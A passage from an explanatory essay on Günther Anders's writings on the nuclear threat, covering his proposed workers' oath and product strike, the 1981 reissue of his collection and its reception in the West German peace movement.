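Before asking people to act, Anders wants them to be clear about who is threatening whom, so he speaks of murder rather than suicide. Dries and Walker quote his remark on page 180 that the singular "humanity" is misleading here. A fisherman in Peru threatens nobody with extinction, but talk of humanity's suicide puts him on the same level as the governments, officers and firms that do.

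Yet Anders also needs the idea of a single humanity when he calls for resistance. The political monthly Blätter quotes a passage from his 1956 book in which he writes that the bomb has made people into one humanity, which religions and empires could not do. "The falling roof becomes our roof," he says, and "we" are truly "we" only as people about to die. By the time of the collection he was more cautious. He argues that everyone ought to resist the bomb because it threatens everyone, but he calls this united humanity a "pure postulate". Marx expected the workers to recognise themselves as a class because they shared a misery that others escaped. Anders argues that the nuclear threat is hard to recognise because it spares nobody.

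The two uses of the word are compatible. Everyone on a bus has a reason to stop a drunk driver, although only one person is driving. It is harder to say what the passengers owe one another. Anders concedes on page 108 that fear of the world's end is a luxury for the poor. Parents who cannot feed their children this week have a more urgent emergency, and it is unfair to ask them to put it aside for a danger that richer countries created.

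It is also somewhat unclear who the murderers are. The publisher's notice for the 2003 edition quotes Anders as saying that he is fighting no particular opponent but "the atomic situation as such", and that former enemies should unite against it. But a situation cannot commit murder, and if everyone whose work contributes to the weapons shares the guilt, the culprits include a large part of the industrial world. Anders needed to distinguish degrees of responsibility. A president who can order an attack bears far more of it than a clerk who checks invoices, yet he proposes the same oath for both.

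### The Hippocratic oath and the product strike

Anders wants everyone who works to take a version of the Hippocratic oath, which commits doctors to help the sick and do them no harm. Those who take it promise not to accept or carry out any job without first checking whether it is, directly or indirectly, "work of annihilation". If it is, they must refuse it or give it up, even against their superiors' orders and to their own disadvantage. They must also explain to others who do such work what that work contributes to.

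The product strike puts this promise into practice, and no pay rise would settle it. Anders had already written in 1956 that the decisive question was now what people make, rather than who makes it, how, or how many. In the 1964 speech he described the strike as a gain in freedom, because people are free only if they have a say in what they produce and in what it does to the world.

Anders expressly includes scientists in his appeal. He accuses them of hiding behind a false ideal of objectivity and of believing that their work has nothing to do with politics. In the Göttingen declaration, eighteen physicists had stated that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons, but they had also called for the promotion of peaceful nuclear energy "by all means". Reactors can also produce plutonium for bombs, so even these physicists had not settled which work counts as work of annihilation.

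Anders raises the main objections himself. Employers can replace a lone striker and continue production as before. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in 1944 on grounds of conscience, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. The effect of a refusal depends largely on how rare the striker's skills are. If a weapons programme needs twenty specialists and the country has only thirty, eleven refusals are enough to stop it. If the programme also needs a thousand fitters and the country has a hundred thousand, even ten thousand refusals make no difference. A universal oath gives everyone the same duty, but its effect would come almost entirely from small groups of experts.

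Basic research raises another problem. Anders writes that such research is ambiguous by nature, since nobody can tell in advance whether a discovery will serve good or ill. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in 1938, they were not working on a weapon, and the check that the oath requires would have turned up nothing. Anders admits that stopping all such research on suspicion might sacrifice the good along with the bad. The oath can therefore bind scientists only once a purpose becomes visible. That still covers most of the work on a bomb, including its design, testing and manufacture.

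Two further difficulties are at least as serious. First, the division of labour and military secrecy prevent workers from checking what their work is for. Second, Anders addressed his appeal to the endangered of all countries, but workers in the West could strike legally, while a Soviet arms worker who tried it risked prison. A successful product strike in the West alone would have produced the Soviet monopoly that Jaspers feared.

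Anders admits that, after these concessions, the product strike is no longer a way to abolish the bomb. He calls individual strikes pointless, wants the strikers to go into politics, at least as a recognised opposition, and describes his reflections as "pure aporetics", an account of difficulties without a solution. Dries and Walker consider this modesty more interesting than the proposal. The strike is still a sound rule for specialists who are hard to replace. The duty to inform others also holds even when someone else takes the striker's job, because a person who leaves and says why tells former colleagues what they did not know because of the division of labour. For everyone else, Anders hopes for a "hydra of good will", many separate initiatives that resist wherever they find an opportunity. These initiatives would also have to support the people who give up their wages, as unions do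 in an ordinary strike.

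## The 1981 reissue and the West German peace movement

Anders had set his hopes on many separate initiatives, but by 1972 few people were still campaigning against the bomb. That changed after December 1979, when NATO responded to the Soviet SS-20 missiles with its double-track decision to station new medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe and, at the same time, offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. West Germany was to receive a large share of the American weapons, the Pershing II and the cruise missile. The protests that followed became one of the largest mass movements in the history of the Federal Republic, and the collection was reissued while the movement was growing.

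### What changed in the book

The 1981 edition left the essays unchanged but had a new title, subtitle and preface. The subtitle changed from "Gedanken über die atomare Situation" ("Thoughts on the Atomic Situation") to "Radikale Überlegungen zum atomaren Zeitalter" ("Radical Reflections on the Atomic Age"). The words "zum atomaren Zeitalter" were probably there in 1981 rather than added in a later printing, since Mosshammer lists the full subtitle among the changes of 1981, and Dries and Walker, who cite the 1981 edition, give it in the same form. A library catalogue entry for the second edition omits these words, but cataloguers often shorten subtitles.

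In the preface Anders insists that his theses still hold because the catastrophe is still possible. He thinks nuclear power stations are dangerous too, but complains that the "Atomproblem" distracts people from the problem of nuclear war. Mosshammer takes him to mean that people were fighting nuclear energy and forgetting the threat of war.

A prefatory note ("Vorbemerkung"), probably from 1972, follows the preface and is easily confused with it. The remarks on pages XI and XII about the dead protest movement and the growing fear of environmental poisoning seem to belong to this note. In both texts Anders complains that another danger has drawn attention away from the bomb, but the campaign against nuclear power stations became a mass movement only in the mid-1970s, after the first edition.

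Anders's complaint was fair for the later 1970s, when protests against reactors drew much larger crowds than protests against missiles, but it was becoming outdated by the time the preface appeared. The editors' summary for *Kommentar zum raschen Anwachsen der Angst vor atomarer Bedrohung* (1981), in German History in Documents and Images, states that fear of nuclear annihilation linked the environmental protests with the growing peace movement. People who had learned to organise against a reactor could use the same skills against a missile base, so opposing reactors may have led them to oppose missiles.

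Anders himself later treated the two dangers together in *Ten theses on Chernobyl* (Anders, 2014), the English text of an address he wrote in 1986 for a congress of doctors against nuclear war. He greets his audience as "contemporaries of the end times" and counts these theses as his third series on the subject, after those of 1957 and 1959.

### The evidence for its readers

In *Noah und Kassandra*, a dissertation on the outlook of the peace movement between 1979 and 1984, Warneke (2017) notes that the general public paid little attention to the double-track decision until the summer of 1981. That June the Protestant church congress (Kirchentag), a large gathering of lay people, met in Hamburg under the motto "Fear not", though many who attended were afraid. In the same month, Bittorf (1981), in *Die Wiederkehr der Angst*, compared people who worried about society's other problems, but not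 about its survival, to a man in a minefield worrying about his pension. In October some 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn.

Reviewing the new edition in a Protestant weekly on 29 November 1981, the critic Werner Fuld wrote that the Hamburg congress had "rediscovered" Anders's theses, that thousands had read them there and that working groups had discussed them. Fuld was writing five months after the congress, and it is hard to see how anyone could have counted the readers. It is also unclear what they read. "Theses" may mean the "Thesen zum Atomzeitalter", a text of a few pages that is easy to copy and hand round, so thousands could have read it in Hamburg without having a copy of the book.

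Two other reviewers praised the book just as warmly. In September 1982 Heinrich Vormweg called it no less topical than before in "Vorwärts", the newspaper of the Social Democrats. The party was then bitterly divided over the missiles, which its chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, had supported. In November 1983 Volker Beck, a psychology student in Giessen, described the book in "Psychologie heute" as a "key book for the vast field of false consciousness". He particularly valued what Anders wrote about feelings.

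Beck also sent Anders a six-page letter, dated 15 January 1984. He was glad that the peace movement had "finally" discovered Anders's books, and he thought they had a growing influence on its theory and practice. This is the most direct statement of their influence, but Beck was an admirer writing to Anders himself. The letter also came two months after the Bundestag had approved the missiles, when the movement was close to losing its strength.

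Dries and Walker cite an August 1986 interview in "Der Spiegel" as a sign that Anders's influence reached the state chancellery in Saarbrücken, where the Social Democrat Oskar Lafontaine was premier of the Saarland. The interview shows that Lafontaine, a prominent opponent of the missiles, took an interest in Anders, but it is weak evidence of Anders's influence on the protests, which had peaked three years earlier.

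Warneke's evidence is better because it includes the movement's own papers. A Freiburg group called Women for Peace made long excerpts from "Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen". Two educationalists on a peace committee in the Upper Rhine region named Anders and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker among their main sources. Petra Kelly, a founder of the Greens, invoked Anders in the Bundestag debate of November 1983. Several other well-known opponents of the missiles, including the former general Gert Bastian and the Social Democrat Erhard Eppler, invoked him in their writings.

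But when Warneke asked participants which books had been especially widespread, they tended to name others: "Ende" by Anton Andreas Guha, a story of nuclear war, and "The Fate of the Earth" by the American journalist Jonathan Schell. He concludes that Anders's readers were mostly people who had been active for some time and wanted to understand the subject better.

This is slightly at odds with the title of Warneke's study, which takes its Noah from the fable that opens Anders's collection and its Cassandra from Christa Wolf's 1983 story. Warneke calls both core texts of the movement, though he adds that such a mixed movement had no canon. He chose the fable mainly because its unheeded prophet resembles the movement so closely. That resemblance makes the fable a good model for a historian, but it does not show that the protesters had read it. They could also have found Noah elsewhere, since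 Warneke mentions that hundreds of church projects had taken the name "Ark" from the 1970s onwards.

The sales figures also suggest a small but committed readership. According to Dries and Walker, the book had sold more than 13,000 copies by the end of the 1980s. If this includes the whole first printing of 3,300, the new edition and later ones sold about 10,000 copies in that decade. Warneke estimates that the movement probably had a million people at its height in the autumn of 1983, so about one copy was sold for every hundred protesters. The ideas could also have reached people who hadn't bought the book, through borrowed copies and quotations in speeches. Dries and Walker leave the question of how widely they spread to future research.

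### What the movement took from him, and what others offered

The peace movement's clearest debt to Anders is its defence of fear. Politicians who supported the missiles could dismiss frightened protesters as hysterical. Anders had already answered such charges by telling his readers to have the courage to be afraid, and Eppler cited him on this point. In the Bundestag, Kelly distinguished a right fear, of the destruction of all life, from a wrong fear, of the Soviet Union.

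The Swiss psychoanalyst Paul Parin took up Anders's idea that the danger is too large to set off a reaction. To explain this, he argued that people who feel powerless against a great danger deny it or stop feeling anything about it, and attach their fear to a smaller one that they think they can do something about. This improves on Anders because it explains why people who seemed calm about nuclear war could be very anxious about the Russians, and because it takes account of their powerlessness, which Anders had neglected.

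Parin went on to describe deterrence as a system of delusion. The theologian Uta Ranke-Heinemann wanted psychiatric examinations for leading politicians and regarded support for deterrence as a symptom. Warneke objects that people who argue this way treat opponents as patients and rule out in advance that they might have reasons. He is right, and the word "apocalypse-blindness" is easily misused this way, because it implies that opponents cannot see the danger and that arguing with them is pointless. Anders at least thought that nearly everyone suffered from this blindness, himself included.

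Parin and Beck belong to a notable group of documented readers who had a professional interest in illness and the mind. Parin's essay appeared in 1985 in a volume from the doctors' peace movement. The same volume contains "Hippokrates und Holocaust", in which the literary scholar Walter Jens discusses the responsibility of science and also refers to Anders. Anders's proposal of a Hippocratic oath for all workers had an obvious appeal for doctors, whose profession already had such an oath. There is much less evidence that workers in the arms industry took it up.

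Most of his other ideas were available elsewhere:

- The British historian E. P. Thompson argued in an essay on "exterminism", which appeared in German in "Das Argument" in 1981, that the arms race had acquired a momentum of its own. The good or bad intentions of either side therefore mattered little, and a third world war might break out although nobody wanted it.
- Schell devoted a chapter of "The Fate of the Earth" to the loss of all future generations, one of the main themes of "Die Frist".
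- The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm had used nuclear weapons in 1961 as an example of Marx's idea that people's own products come to rule them. His book first appeared in German in 1981, so Anders was not the only author whose warnings from around 1960 publishers now brought back.
- Christians had a reason of their own. In June 1982 the leadership of the Reformed churches' association declared that the question of nuclear weapons concerned the confession of faith itself. Wiechmann (2017) considers the influence of this "No without any Yes" on the movement remarkable.

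Even the defence of fear had sources other than Anders. One activist, Klaus Gerosa, supported it with the novelist Erich Kästner's remark that people without fear have no imagination. Warneke also finds it in the older pacifist view that courage in war merely means fearing disgrace more than death. The movement would therefore probably have thought and acted much the same without Anders. He gave its more theoretically minded members a set of precise terms and connected them in a short book.

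Many activists, unlike Anders, gave the catastrophe a date. Participants in a 1983 hunger strike expected a nuclear war within one or two years. The physicist Joachim Wernicke wrote that, if the Pershing II missiles came, the summer of 1983 would probably be "our last". The larger organisations were more careful and spoke only of a grave danger. Anders did not think the end inevitable. Warneke nevertheless counts the certainty of disaster among the beliefs that Anders's fable shares with the movement. Noah holds that belief in the fable, but Anders's theses do not.

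Many activists also blamed the United States. Warneke describes Ronald Reagan as a hate figure for the movement and finds a widespread belief that Washington intended to destroy the Soviet Union. Anders, in principle, blamed the bomb itself, whoever owned it.

Focusing on the deployment date did the movement more harm. The Bundestag approved the missiles on 22 November 1983, the first arrived soon afterwards, and no war came. Public interest vanished almost at once, and by the middle of 1984 the movement could no longer mobilise large crowds. A few activists went on blockading the missile base at Mutlangen until 1987. By then their supporters were complaining in court that convictions would ruin the careers of young protesters, which assumed that society had a future. In Anders's view, neither the arrival of the missiles nor the 1987 treaty that removed them began or ended an age. This was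 a better reason to keep protesting than a deadline, but it is hard to draw large crowds to protest against a danger that never ends.

### The quarrel of 1986 and the later editions

Anders lost many of his allies after Chernobyl. In December 1986 the magazine "natur" printed what Mosshammer describes as an interview, in which Anders argued that peaceful protest had failed and defended violence against the nuclear lobby as self-defence. Even close companions rejected this, and a volume of the replies, "Gewalt – ja oder nein" ("Violence: Yes or No"), appeared in 1987.

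The break was unsurprising, since the mainstream of the peace movement had been non-violent throughout. Anders maintained that violence could only be a provisional means to a state without violence. His own theory weakens this assurance, because if the emergency never ends, there is no point at which the provisional violence would stop.

The book stayed in print. Dries and Walker count four further editions by 1986. Their count must include the 1981 reissue, because the sixth edition came out only in 1993. Warneke's count of five editions between 1981 and 1993 is consistent with this.

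| Edition | Year | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| First, as "Endzeit und Zeitenende" | 1972 | 3,300 printed |
| Second, as "Die atomare Drohung" | 1981 | |
| Third to fifth | by 1986 | a good 13,000 sold in all by the end of the 1980s |
| Sixth | 1993 | |
| Seventh | 2003 | 2,750 printed |
| Eighth | 2023 | over 17,000 sold in all |

After the 1980s, the book sold about 4,000 copies in more than thirty years, or little more than a hundred a year. A French translation appeared in 2006/07 and a Japanese one in 2016, and Dries and Walker report plans for a Norwegian one in 2025. They know of English translations only of individual texts.

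Dries and Walker would like the book to find new use as a handbook for the Anthropocene, the age in which human activity shapes the whole planet. They point to the return of nuclear threats with Russia's war against Ukraine, the growth of operational arsenals and a revival of apocalyptic thinking because of climate change. They name Bruno Latour, who wrote on the climate, and Jean-Luc Nancy, who wrote on the Fukushima reactor disaster, among the philosophers who have drawn on Anders. They concede that parts of the book have aged, especially its references to political events that few readers now recognise.

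The book is easier to recommend on the nuclear threat than on the climate, because readers can skip the dated allusions and apply its nuclear argument directly. On the climate, it is useful mainly for its account of the division of conscience, which applies equally to a worker at a coal-fired power station and one in an arms factory.
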